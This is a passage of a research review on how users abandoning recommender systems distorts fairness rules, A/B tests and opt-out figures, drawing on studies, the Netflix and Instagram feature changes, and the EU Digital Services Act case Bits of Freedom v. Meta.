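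Suppose the best threshold is 40 for one group and 60 for a larger one. If the system can use separate thresholds, each group gets its best one, however small the group is. If everyone must have the same threshold, minimising average error will usually put it closer to 60 than to 40. People in the smaller group then get worse decisions and leave more often, which moves the threshold even closer to 60.

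Two other common rules have the same effect. One requires both groups to receive "yes" decisions at the same rate. The other requires that people who should get a "no" are equally likely to get a "yes" in either group (equal false positive rates). Under each rule, the two groups' thresholds must move in the same direction, so the groups compete. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, once one group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling.

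The badly served group's share of users doesn't necessarily fall to zero. If equal numbers join each group and retention settles at 90% in one and 80% in the other, the first group ends up twice as large. In simulations with artificial data, though, the final mix was often heavily skewed, even when more newcomers joined the group that lost out. The researchers also used real census data on income, which don't record anyone leaving a service, so they added the departures themselves.

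A rule that gives both groups the same average error keeps their shares of users steady if errors are what drive people away. But it can do this by making one group worse off without helping the other. Suppose each group already has its best threshold, with error rates of 10% and 20%, and the share of users who leave each round equals the error rate. If 1,000 newcomers join each group per round, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. The second group's error can't go any lower, so the only way to equalise is to raise the first group's to 20%. Both groups then settle at 5,000.

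Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule should equalise across groups whatever makes people leave. In lending, for example, that may be the rate of rejections rather than the rate of errors. A company that doesn't know why its users leave can't be sure of choosing the right rule.

### Why an early A/B test can misjudge the long run

Departures change the mix of users slowly, and most A/B tests end long before the mix changes. In *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, Ma (2024) analyses this problem with a simple model in which equal numbers of new users join a well-served and a badly served segment. Recommendation quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.75 for the first segment and 0.25 for the second. Within each segment, half of the new users are three times as likely to leave as the other half, for reasons the system can't detect.

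Well-served people stay longer, so they make up three quarters of current users even though they are only half of the newcomers. Now the company adopts an algorithm that raises quality for the badly served segment to 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served segment to 0.70. With 1,000 newcomers a month, Ma's formulas give these results:

| Measure | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first month | New algorithm, long run |
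|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users who leave each month | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Well-served users | 5,333 | 5,240 | 4,491 |
| Badly served users | 1,778 | 1,903 | 2,370 |
| All users | 7,111 | 7,142 | 6,862 |

In a one-month test, the company would see higher quality and fewer departures, so it would launch the change. The total number of users stays above its old level for six months, then falls below it. The badly served segment has high turnover, so its gains appear quickly. The well-served segment loses only slightly more people each month, but those people would have stayed for a long time.

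In this example, the average hides a loss for the majority. Ma's formulas also allow the reverse. Suppose another algorithm lowers quality for the badly served segment from 0.25 to 0.17 and raises it for the well-served segment from 0.75 to 0.77. A one-month test would show lower average quality and more departures, so the company would probably reject the algorithm. But in the long run the service would have about 7,400 users, 4% more than before, even though the badly served segment would shrink to about 1,600. Waiting for the mix to settle gives a better forecast of the total, but it makes the total even less sensitive to the users who leave soonest. A company that wants to protect those users still needs separate results for each segment.

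Ma's model has no retraining and keeps the number of newcomers constant. A service with a poor reputation in one group would probably attract fewer newcomers from that group, which would speed up the group's decline.

Live experiments confirm that early tests can be wrong, though the known cases have a different cause. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes tests at the gaming platform Roblox. A new format for the images that represent recommended content had no significant effect in tests before launch, but analyses after launch found a benefit. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did consistently better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators adapted their images to the new format and that the system needed wider use to gather suitable data. They give no figures and no results by user group.

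### Whether the assumptions hold

The spiral depends on how much quality affects whether people leave. If people stay out of habit, or leave because they have moved house or run out of money, |ν′| is small and equal groups remain stable. The direct evidence on whether poor recommendations drive people away comes from studies of real users rather than from models.

Users can also distort the data without leaving. Wang, Chen and colleagues simulated a service with five users and five items, and compared random recommendations with a system that repeatedly learned from its own past recommendations. The second system got 17% more clicks (2,916 against 2,484), but two users clicked far less, and the two least active users' share of all clicks fell from 36% to 14%. The system was therefore learning much less from two users, even though all five had stayed.

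Who replaces departing users can matter more than how many leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) simulates a service with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, members of the first group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and members of the second have a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves and is replaced by a newcomer. The newcomer's chance of belonging to each group equals that group's current share of users.

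Under these rules, the first group's expected share falls from just under 50% to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty. If newcomers were instead split evenly between the groups, its share would settle at about 45%, even though its members would leave just as often. A service that grows through personal invitations is therefore at more risk of this decline than one that advertises widely.

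The simulation also reproduces the rising average. As the first group shrinks, the share of users who get a recommendation climbs from 45% towards 50%, although each group's chance of getting one stays the same. This happens even if the system doesn't retrain.

To leave, people also need an alternative, either a rival service or going without recommendations. Without one, they stay, and their poor experience continues to lower the average. Leaving may solve their problem if the alternative is good.

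*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services that compete for the same groups. Each group shifts towards the services that are most accurate for it, and each service retrains on the users it has. In this model, the total error across all groups never rises. Apart from some finely balanced cases, the system can settle only when each group uses a single service. In the earlier example where the right answers were −1 and 1, two services could each specialise in one group and remove the error completely. The first service's average would improve after one group left, and the people who left would be better off too.

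But competition doesn't protect everyone. The researchers simulated 50 groups and repeatedly split one service into two. Total error fell as the number of services grew, but error rose for some groups. A very small group can get extremely poor results, because no service gains much by specialising in it. The model also leaves out how much data a new service needs before it can compete.

### The missing field evidence

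No known field study has documented the full spiral, in which a group gets worse recommendations, leaves at a higher rate because of them, and then gets still worse recommendations once the system retrains on the remaining users. As recently as 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues illustrated the process with an invented population. The published evidence consists of theory and simulation, though a company may have seen the spiral happen without publishing the results.

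Ordinary A/B tests are poorly suited to detecting the spiral. Both versions usually train on data from the whole service, so if the new version drives away part of a small group, the old version loses the same training data. The comparison can reveal the departures but misses much of the damage from retraining on less data. Zheng and Zhao propose training each version only on data from its own users. This would fix the problem, but they warn that it can be too expensive on a large service.

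Such a test would also have to continue through several rounds of retraining. If the spiral is occurring, recommendations should get worse with each round for the members of the group who stay. If the quality of their recommendations holds steady while others leave, the average is still misleading, but the departures aren't making the recommender worse.

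## Whether poor recommendations make people ignore or leave the feature

A major airline's email campaigns provide some evidence that an unsuitable recommendation makes people less likely to respond to the next one. *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, by Bastani, Harsha and colleagues, analyses seven campaigns that the airline sent to members of its loyalty scheme over a year. A marketing team picked the destinations, and every member got the same discounted offers. The data show which of the 130,510 customers clicked the link in each email.

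The researchers applied collaborative filtering to clicks on the first five campaigns to estimate how well the sixth and seventh offers suited each customer. They then used both estimates to predict who clicked on the seventh email. If people judged each email on its own merits, the estimate for the sixth offer would not improve that prediction.

In fact, customers were more likely to click if the sixth offer had suited them. The researchers used logistic regression, which models the odds of a click. The coefficient was 0.06 for the previous offer's score and 0.02 for the current one's, each with a standard error of 0.01. One more point on the previous offer's score therefore raised the odds of a click by about 6% (e^0.06 ≈ 1.06). From the model's baseline, this would raise the chance of a click from 2.6% to about 2.8%. The practical size of the effect is hard to judge because the units of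 the score are unclear.

Bastani and colleagues argue that the estimate is unbiased because the airline chose the destinations before the first campaign and sent everyone the same offers, so it can't have sent better offers to keener customers. But this also means that any difference in the scores for an offer comes from the customers. The scores are based on their past clicks, so people who click on most emails may score highly for every offer. Including the seventh offer's score removes only part of this problem. Oddly, the previous offer also appears to matter three times as much as the current one. The researchers call the results "suggestive rather than definitive".

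A better test would randomly vary the sixth offer customers receive, then send everyone the same seventh. Even then, a customer who didn't click might have given up on the emails or just not wanted that trip.

In experiments, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, found that people sometimes ignored unsolicited advice, or reacted against it, when it contradicted their first impression of the options. This isn't quite the same as reacting to poor recommendations, because good advice can also contradict a first impression.

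### When learning someone's tastes drives them away

A recommender has to learn what new customers like by showing them products, and some of these will be unsuitable. Bastani and colleagues modeled the risk that such recommendations drive customers away. In their model, each customer has a tolerance threshold, ρ. The customer stays if a recommended product is worth at least ρ to them, and otherwise leaves for good with probability p. If p is 10%, 35% of customers remain after ten unsuitable recommendations.

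No method can keep every customer in this model. If some customers tolerate only one product and others tolerate only another, any first recommendation risks losing some of them. The researchers also proved that with some catalogues, standard learning methods eventually lose every customer, because they keep trying products that the customer won't tolerate.

Their remedy is to restrict the catalogue before learning begins. For each product, software estimates the probability that a random new customer would tolerate it. It then picks the set of products with the highest total probability in which no two differ by more than a chosen distance, γ. After that, it learns each customer's tastes in the usual way but recommends only products from this set. A larger γ makes the set more likely to include a customer's favourite product, but also more likely to include one that drives the customer away.

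With this method, Bastani and colleagues deliberately "compromise on tail customers", people with unusual tastes whose favourites may not be in the set. They argue that such customers are rare and that catering to them would put mainstream customers at risk.

In simulations based on MovieLens ratings, the restricted method kept customers about 1.8 times as long as the standard methods when p was 10%, and 2.3 times as long when p was 100%. When p was 1%, restricting the catalogue made little difference. The researchers report only averages over all simulated customers, which could hide the losses the method causes for customers with unusual tastes.

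The paper set its tolerance thresholds by assuming that users with fewer than 27 ratings had left because of poor recommendations. These users did give slightly lower ratings, 3.56 out of 5 compared with 3.67 for everyone else. The paper calls this difference highly significant, but its standard errors, 0.10 and 0.04, suggest that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Recommendation mistakes matter less if users who leave come back. The proof that no method can satisfy everyone doesn't hold when users are away for only a short time, about ten steps or fewer in a relationship that could last 100 steps.

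Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, study a harsher case, in which users leave at the first item they dislike and the service can't tell who they are. In one example, half of the users are of each type. The first type likes items in category A 95% of the time and items in category B 79% of the time. For the second type, the figures are 10% and 81%. Someone who likes each item with probability q will like q/(1 − q) items on average before leaving, which gives these results:

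| Recommendations | Items liked, first type | Items liked, second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always category B | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Always category A | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 |

A random user is more likely to like a first recommendation from category B, but always recommending category A more than doubles the average. It also makes 90% of the second type of user leave immediately, instead of 19%. Category A would still give the higher average if the second type made up 78% of users, because the users who like category A stay so long.

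If the service could recognise its users, it could give each type its favourite category and reach an average of 11.6. Most real users also tolerate an occasional bad suggestion, so the example exaggerates the conflict.

### What people say about wasted time

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when a recommendation looks appealing but turns out to be a waste of time. They call this "tolerance" because the person puts up with something unwanted before giving up on it.

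They ran two surveys through CSDN, a Chinese community for software developers, and received 6,644 and 3,864 responses. After excluding people who weren't aware of recommender systems in their daily lives, they had 5,556 and 2,879. In the first survey, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. The second survey asked what happens when people explore something and then lose interest:

- 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or that their time had been wasted.
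- 67% said they would think less of the recommendation feature if it happened more often.
- 70% said that if it became more common, they would gradually get bored and exit or close the platform.
- 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if it kept happening.

The last two answers are weak evidence of what people do. The questions describe a service that keeps failing and encourage people to agree that they would leave. People could agree without having to leave, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone left. Software developers may also be unusually willing to try alternatives.

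The answers are even weaker evidence about whether people would give up recommendations while keeping the app. Zou and colleagues interpret the third answer as meaning that people would quit the recommendation function, but the question was about closing the platform. Elsewhere, the questionnaire listed leaving the recommendation channel for another part of the app as a possible reaction to a disappointing item, but someone who does that once may return the next day.

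### Records of clicks and viewing

The researchers next looked for the same pattern in records from the shopping site Taobao and the short-video app Kuaishou. On Taobao, they counted clicks that didn't lead users to buy the item or save it to a basket or list of favourites. On Kuaishou, they measured how much of each video people watched. They checked whether each person was less active the following week. The Taobao samples had about 143,000 users each and the Kuaishou samples about 27,000.

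On both services, people with more signs of wasted time were more likely to become less active. On Taobao, however, the same clicks count towards both measures, because the researchers defined activity as the number of items clicked. Suppose a shopper who normally clicks on 20 items a week clicks on 60 while looking for a sofa, then returns to 20. The busy week has many clicks without a purchase, and the next week shows a fall in activity, even if the shopper was happy with the recommendations.

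The Kuaishou result avoids this problem because it is based on the share of each video watched. But people who are losing interest in the app, or have less free time, may watch less of each video one week and fewer videos the next, so the records can't show whether poor recommendations caused the decline.

### A live test of retention

Zou and colleagues then ran an A/B test on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users. The platform's ranking model had treated every click as a sign of interest. In the new version, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they did on average. The test covered one list of recommendations on the app's homepage.

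The researchers tried counting the other clicks as a lack of interest, and also tried counting them as weak interest, with less weight the further the viewing fell below the person's average. Suppose the model had predicted an 80% chance of a click on a video that someone clicked on and soon abandoned. Ordinary training gives this prediction an error of −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Treating the click as a lack of interest raises the error to −ln 0.2, or 1.61, so the model learns to rank similar videos lower. Treating it as weak interest with a weight of 0.3 reduces the error to 0.07, so the click has little influence.

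Each method had two test groups of 80,000 users, with comparison groups of similar size, and each test lasted seven days:

| Treatment of short views | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of interest, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Lack of interest, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

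If these changes are relative and half of the users normally return the next day, the largest change would be about 270 more returning users out of 80,000.

The paper gives no margins of error, and the daily results varied between −1.82% and +2.70%. If we treat the days as independent, none of the four increases is clearly distinguishable from zero. But retention was higher on 21 of the 28 days, and the average increase over all 28 was about 0.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The change probably helped a little, though 0.67% is the largest of the four increases, all of them uncertain.

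Random assignment makes this test better evidence than the surveys or the activity records. It shows that changing the recommendations can affect whether people come back. It doesn't show that wasted time had been driving them away, because the new version also changed which videos people saw, and the researchers didn't ask users whether they felt less frustrated. Their definition of wasted time is also rough, since even someone who enjoys every video will watch some for less than their own average.

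In three of the four groups, people spent less time on the platform, but retention rose. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because users wasted less time on videos they didn't want. If so, a company that judged the change by time spent would have rejected an improvement.

Seven days is also too short to see how many people eventually leave. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experiments, describes a YouTube test in which more diverse homepage recommendations increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day. The effect grew over more than four months. When the music service Pandora experimented with the number of adverts, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. People may respond differently to adverts than to recommendations, but both results suggest that a one-week test can miss much of the effect.

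### Stopping to reset the feed

People sometimes stop using a service to get better recommendations from it later. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu, a social app for sharing photos and videos. Twelve said they had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations no longer matched their interests or became too repetitive.

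Some users took a break from an app to try to change what it recommended. One wanted to "let the recommendation system cool down". Another got a flood of videos about AI after watching a couple about OpenAI. He stopped using the app for a while and saw fewer of them when he came back. Others uninstalled an app or moved to one that relied less on personalisation.

Repetitive recommendations can be accurate in the narrow way that offline tests measure accuracy. Someone who watches two videos about AI may well watch a third, so a test that hides the third video would count recommending it as a correct prediction. But the same person may be tired of the subject by the tenth video.

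Most interviewees had milder ways to change their feeds. Twenty-one marked posts as "not interested", 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and 19 searched for something new to influence what the app showed them. A rise in searches can therefore mean that people are trying to improve their recommendations or that they are looking elsewhere for what they want.

Three people switched off personalisation, either to protect their privacy or to avoid becoming addicted. All three later switched it back on because the unpersonalised feed was less relevant and engaging. One said his use of Xiaohongshu had dropped significantly while it was off.

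These interviews are useful for understanding why people stop, but not for estimating how many do. Li and colleagues recruited active users, most of them aged 18 to 25, so the sample excluded anyone who had left all these platforms for good. Twelve participants (35%) had stopped or switched, but that percentage can't be generalized to all users.

### Four kinds of disengagement

A user who is unhappy with recommendations can ignore them, take a break, switch them off or leave the product. Each shows up in different figures:

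| What the user does | Where it shows up | Where it can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the recommendations but keeps using the product | Share of users who choose any recommended item; share of viewing that starts from a recommendation | Retention and total use |
| Pauses, then returns | Days with a visit; time between visits | Retention measured only after a longer period |
| Switches the feature or its personalisation off | Number of users with the setting off | Click rate among those who still see recommendations |
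| Leaves the product | Cancellations; long-term retention among everyone originally enrolled | Any average over active users |

Dissatisfied users can lower or raise the overall click rate, depending on whether they ignore the recommendations or switch them off. Suppose 80 users click on 10% of the recommendations they see, 20 users click on 2%, and everyone sees the same number. The overall rate is 8.4%. If the 20 stop clicking but still scroll past the recommendations, the rate falls to 8%, but if they switch the recommendations off, it rises to 10% because only the other 80 users are counted.

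Short tests can't show whether people have stopped using a feature temporarily or for good. Someone who takes a two-week break counts as lost in a seven-day test but as retained if the company checks again after a month. A company has to follow the same people for longer to find out how many come back. It should also keep these figures separate from any fall in use caused by the company withdrawing the feature.

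Users who switch personalisation off clearly do not want it, but they may have reasons other than poor recommendations, as the three interviewees' reasons show. Where there is no such setting, users can avoid recommendations only by ignoring them or leaving, so a low number of opt-outs may reflect a lack of choice.

### Whether people with unusual tastes leave more often

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used about 410 million interactions to compare how often niche and mainstream listeners left a large commercial music service. They classed people as niche listeners if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular items, and as mainstream listeners if at least 70% were with popular ones. Close to half of the niche listeners left, compared with a quarter of the mainstream listeners. They counted people as having left after 30 days in a row without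 activity, so some may only have paused.

This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that poor recommendations caused it. The reported comparison doesn't adjust for how much people used the service, and people who rarely use a service are more likely to go 30 days without it. They are also more likely to be classed as niche by chance.

Suppose everyone has the same taste and plays popular songs 60% of the time. About 6% of people with only three plays will happen to play three niche songs and count as niche listeners. Among people with 50 plays, almost nobody will reach the threshold of 70% niche plays, but about 10% will reach 70% popular plays. The niche group would consist almost entirely of light users, while the mainstream group would include some heavier ones. The niche group would therefore lose more people even if everyone's recommendations were equally good.

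The researchers also found that people who left tended to click on items further down the list, which fits the idea that they had to search harder for something they liked. They fitted a model to the data in which departures and retraining reinforce each other. Niche users eventually disappear in the model, but this result comes from a simulation.

In Kalra's randomised TipTop experiment, some users with a strong interest in toxic posts left, which suggests that a much worse match can drive away people with a particular taste. LinkedIn's finding about dormant women concerned less frequent visits rather than permanent departures.

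The airline study, the surveys, the interviews and the test of short views don't report separately how many people in minority segments left. No known study measures how many people in such a segment stop using a recommendation feature but keep using the product.

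## Recommendation features withdrawn, cut back or switched off

When a company withdraws or cuts back a recommendation feature, that does not necessarily mean users have turned against recommendations. Netflix removed a shuffle-play button in 2023 and Instagram reduced the number of recommended posts in 2022, but neither company said that people had stopped using recommendations in general. EU law also lets people switch off personalisation on the largest platforms. The number who do so would be useful evidence, but we have found no published figure.

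### Netflix's shuffle-play button

Netflix launched the "Play Something" button in April 2021 for people who couldn't decide what to watch. It immediately started a series or film chosen based on the person's viewing history. Netflix said another click would bring up a new title, one the person was already watching, one from their saved list or one they had left unfinished. On a TV, the button appeared under the profile name, in the side menu and in the tenth row of the homepage.

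Netflix later renamed its shuffle-play button "Surprise Me" and withdrew it in January 2023. A spokeswoman told MarketWatch that use had been relatively low and that people tended to arrive with a specific show, film or genre in mind (quoted in Slashdot, *Netflix Drops 'Surprise Me' Shuffle-Play Button*).

The low use of the button looks like a failure to adopt one feature, and doesn't necessarily mean that people rejected recommendations. The button started a title without letting the viewer choose from several suggestions. Someone who wants a comedy can still use a row of recommended comedies, but the button might start a crime drama. In Netflix's 2025 test, better recommendations raised the share of plays that came from recommendations.

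Low average use can hide a small group that values a feature. Suppose everyone watches equally often, 2% of subscribers start half of their viewing sessions with the button, and nobody else uses it. The button accounts for 1% of all sessions, but removing it affects half of those subscribers' sessions. People who use screen readers might be such a group, since Netflix had made the button work with text-to-speech. They can't glance along rows of posters, so a single button could save them a lot of listening. In her statement, the spokeswoman gave no figures for any group and didn't distinguish people who had tried the button and given up from people who had never tried it.

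### Instagram's retreat in 2022

In July 2022, Instagram was testing a version of its app that opened to full-screen photos and videos. It was also showing people more posts from accounts they didn't follow. After a week of growing criticism, including from the celebrities Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian, it said it would end the test and temporarily show fewer recommended posts.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in an interview in Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes* that people were complaining about several things at once:

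| Complaint | Mosseri's response | What Instagram did |
|---|---|---|
| The full-screen design, tested on a small percentage of users | People were frustrated and "the usage data isn't great" | Phased it out |
| The growth of video | People were sharing and interacting with video more and more | Continued to support it |
| Posts from accounts people don't follow | Too few of them delighted people | Temporarily reduced them |
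| Creators reaching fewer people | The changes usually weren't the cause | Announced no change |

The poor usage data concerned only the full-screen design. Mosseri separately judged that recommendations weren't good enough, but the interview includes no data on this. The episode therefore doesn't show that people had stopped using recommendations. Viewing time for Reels, Instagram's short videos, had grown by 30% in the latest quarter, and many of those videos were recommended.

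Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, still planned to increase recommendations in the long run. That same week, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that recommended posts and accounts made up about 15% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds and a higher share on Instagram. He expected the figure to reach about 30% by the end of 2023. *Instagram admits it has been feeding us too many mediocre videos* (Hearing, 2022), a Fortune report, applies the 15% to both services. Social Media Today has since put the share on Instagram at 50%, but that doesn't show whether Facebook reached 30%.

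These percentages measure what Meta shows people, which isn't the same as what they want. Suppose 30% of users mainly want to see their friends. They like 80% of posts from accounts they follow and 20% of recommended posts. The other 70% of users like 40% of posts from accounts they follow and 70% of recommended ones. The table shows what happens to the number of posts they like, out of every 100 they see, when the recommended share rises from 15% to 50%:

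| Users | 15% recommended | 50% recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly want friends' posts (30%) | 71 | 50 |
| Prefer recommended posts (70%) | 44.5 | 55 |
| Average | 52.5 | 53.5 |

The average rises by one post, while nearly a third of users lose 21.

### Feeds without recommendations

Instagram has repeatedly tested a feed that contains only posts from accounts people follow. Mosseri, Instagram's head, quoted by Social Media Today, said that some people were happy with it and others forgot they were in it. On average, people used Instagram less and less over time and reported being less satisfied. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* reports his figure for the fall.

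Part of the fall may have come from people running out of posts. Someone who follows 50 people can finish reading everything those people posted that day, whereas recommendations never run out. That wouldn't by itself explain why satisfaction also fell, although people may be dissatisfied when they find nothing new.

Mosseri also describes a group that liked the version with the worse average. He doesn't give the group's size or say what its members had in common. Instagram can serve these people by offering the followed-accounts feed as an option, without changing anyone else's feed.

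One person's choice of feed can still affect other people. Mosseri said that friends of people in the test group also used Instagram less, because they received fewer likes, comments and messages. If some of those friends were in the comparison group, the tests would understate the fall in use. For example, if use fell by 50% in the test group and by 5% in the comparison group, the tests would show a fall of about 47%.

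### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as a person's online behaviour. The rule covers services that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

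Under Article 27(3), a platform with several such options must let users change their choice at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service where the content appears. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, relied on both articles in a complaint against YouTube.

Platforms can decide what replaces the personalised feed. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a "Following" feed with the newest posts from followed accounts and no recommendations. TikTok's alternative, according to PhoneArena's *TikTok adapts to EU digital rules*, shows videos popular in the user's area and worldwide. Someone with unusual tastes probably loses more by opting out on TikTok, because popular videos suit common tastes best, while Instagram users can fill their Following feed entirely with obscure accounts.

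### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta in 2025 over how Facebook and Instagram offered their feeds without profiling. The option wasn't prominent, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after users closed them, as Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*.

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice when the user moved to another section or reopened the app. It also ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach in several places, including Facebook's homepage and the Reels sections of both services. The court found that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and was a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people or undermines their choices. The order covered only users in the Netherlands, and Meta faced a penalty of €100,000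 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that the European Commission should decide such questions and that national lawsuits threatened the EU's single set of rules, PYMNTS reports. It also told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*. An appeal court suspended the order until the end of 2025, and Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

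In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. According to the judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta no longer contested the breach of the DSA in this appeal but planned to do so in full proceedings. The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's complaints, that a small downward arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure, because it thought users would recognise the arrow as a menu.

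Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. The case was still pending in August 2026, when Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now appeared to be complying with all the orders. Bits of Freedom had needed months to check this because Meta introduced the changes in phases and often showed different groups of users different versions of the same screen.

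Official audits can confirm that a switch works but miss that it resets a few hours later. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes EY auditors who inspected Facebook and reported that its option "was available and was directly and easily accessible". The paper criticises the audits for overlooking how people experience the controls.

### Why a setting that resets is hard to interpret

When a setting resets itself, the number of people using it says little about how many want it. Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users choose the feed without profiling, and their preference never changes. Each time the app resets, 10% of those still choosing this feed stop bothering:

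| Number of resets | Users still choosing the feed without profiling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 30 | 4 |

Someone who opens the app ten times a day goes through 30 resets in three days. By then, only 0.4% of users still choose a feed that 10% want. A company could truthfully report 10% if it counted everyone who had ever chosen the feed, or 0.4% if it counted only those using it that day.

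A setting that lasts can cause the opposite error, because people who forget they are using it still count as preferring it. Mosseri has remarked that some people forget they are in the followed-accounts feed, which suggests that a few of them might switch back if reminded.

People may also go back to the profiled feed for reasons unrelated to recommendations. Bits of Freedom argued that choosing the non-profiled feed removed essential functions from the app. The appeal court didn't consider this complaint because Bits of Freedom had made no specific claim about it. If the complaint is correct, someone who switches back may only want the missing functions.

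Meta could have used its gradual rollout of the changes to find out how much the old design discouraged people from using the feed without profiling. It said about 4% of users would not see the new version until mid-March 2026. If Meta chose those users at random, it could have compared the share of them using that feed with the share among users who had the new version. The difference would have measured the combined effect of ending the resets and making the option easier to find. Meta doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

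### How many people opt out

We found no published figure for the share of users who switch off personalised recommendations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or any other very large platform. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into how people interact with recommenders, including how often they switch to one without profiling.

The closest figures concern other settings. TikTok has reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg (2026) say in *Measuring Risk* that such totals cannot show whether the tool works. If TikTok had 150 million users in the EU, for example, 1.7% of them would have used the filter. The rest might like their feeds, not know about the filter or doubt that it would help.

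Chapman and Steinberg also studied company documents released in US lawsuits over harm to minors. Adoption among minors of optional safety features, such as screen-time tools and break reminders, was often below 2%, and Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional break reminder. Few people use optional settings, so an opt-out rate of 1% or 2% would be weak evidence that everyone else was satisfied with their recommendations.

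Companies may also have a financial reason to limit how effective such tools are. The documents indicate that TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. The defendants say they haven't yet had a full chance to present other evidence and interpretations.

Even a reliable opt-out rate could hide a problem in a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of all users and 20% of its members opt out. If 1% of everyone else opts out, the overall rate is just under 2%. To show the difference, a company would need to report the rate separately for users with unusual tastes, short histories or less common languages.

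The Next Web reports that Australia has proposed a rule requiring platforms to prompt users to make a choice about their feeds. If everyone had to answer the same question, their answers would be easier to interpret than a count of the people who find a setting in a menu, although the question's wording would influence what people chose.

### Choosing an algorithm on MovieLens

A quarter of users tried a different recommender when the film site MovieLens let them choose. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015), in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, studied 3,005 existing users between November 2014 and March 2015. The site randomly assigned each user one of three recommenders and showed them a notice about a new menu for changing it.

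The menu offered four recommenders. One ranked films by average rating, and the menu described it as "non-personalized". Another recommended films similar to those the user had liked, a third used matrix factorisation, and a fourth based its recommendations on groups of films that the user selected. The researchers named the recommenders after characters in role-playing games, such as Peasant and Wizard, to avoid revealing exactly how each worked.

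Of the people in the study, 748 (24.9%) changed recommender at least once, and 539 (18%) ended up with a different one from the one they started with. A typical switcher made three changes, enough to try each personalised option and return to a favourite, then left the setting alone. The setting kept the user's choice, which Meta's old setting did not.

Matrix factorisation was the most common final choice among people who switched, followed by the recommender based on similar films. Far fewer chose the non-personalised list. Its label may have put some people off, so the result may partly reflect their views on personalisation itself. Still, most of those who switched did so to find a personalised recommender they preferred rather than to avoid personalisation.

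People who started with the non-personalised list were the most likely to switch. Judging from the paper's figures, they were about 304 of the 748 switchers, compared with 246 who started with similar films and 198 with matrix factorisation. If the three groups were equal in size, about 30%, 25% and 20% of their members switched. So roughly 70% of the people given the weakest recommendations never switched, even though the menu was in the bar at the top of the site. Some of them hardly returned, but the result still shows why inaction is a poor measure of satisfaction.

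Among people who joined the study early enough, 83.4% of switchers signed in again at least a week later, compared with 54.5% of the others. This doesn't show that having a choice kept people on the site, because keen users are more likely both to explore a new menu and to return.

Among people who didn't switch, the recommender they started with had no detectable effect on whether they returned. This comparison leaves out everyone who disliked their recommendations enough to change them, so it can't show whether weaker recommendations drive people away.

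The researchers also tested whether they could predict people's choices. In offline tests, the similar-films recommender placed at least one of a person's five most recently rated films in its top 24 for more users than matrix factorisation did, but more people chose matrix factorisation. The age of people's accounts, how many films they had rated and how varied those films were didn't predict who would switch or which recommender they would choose. The researchers didn't report whether people with a taste for unpopular films switched more often.

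These people probably switched more often than ordinary social media users would. They were interested enough in films to rate them, and half had held an account for more than four and a half years.

### The feed controls of 2026

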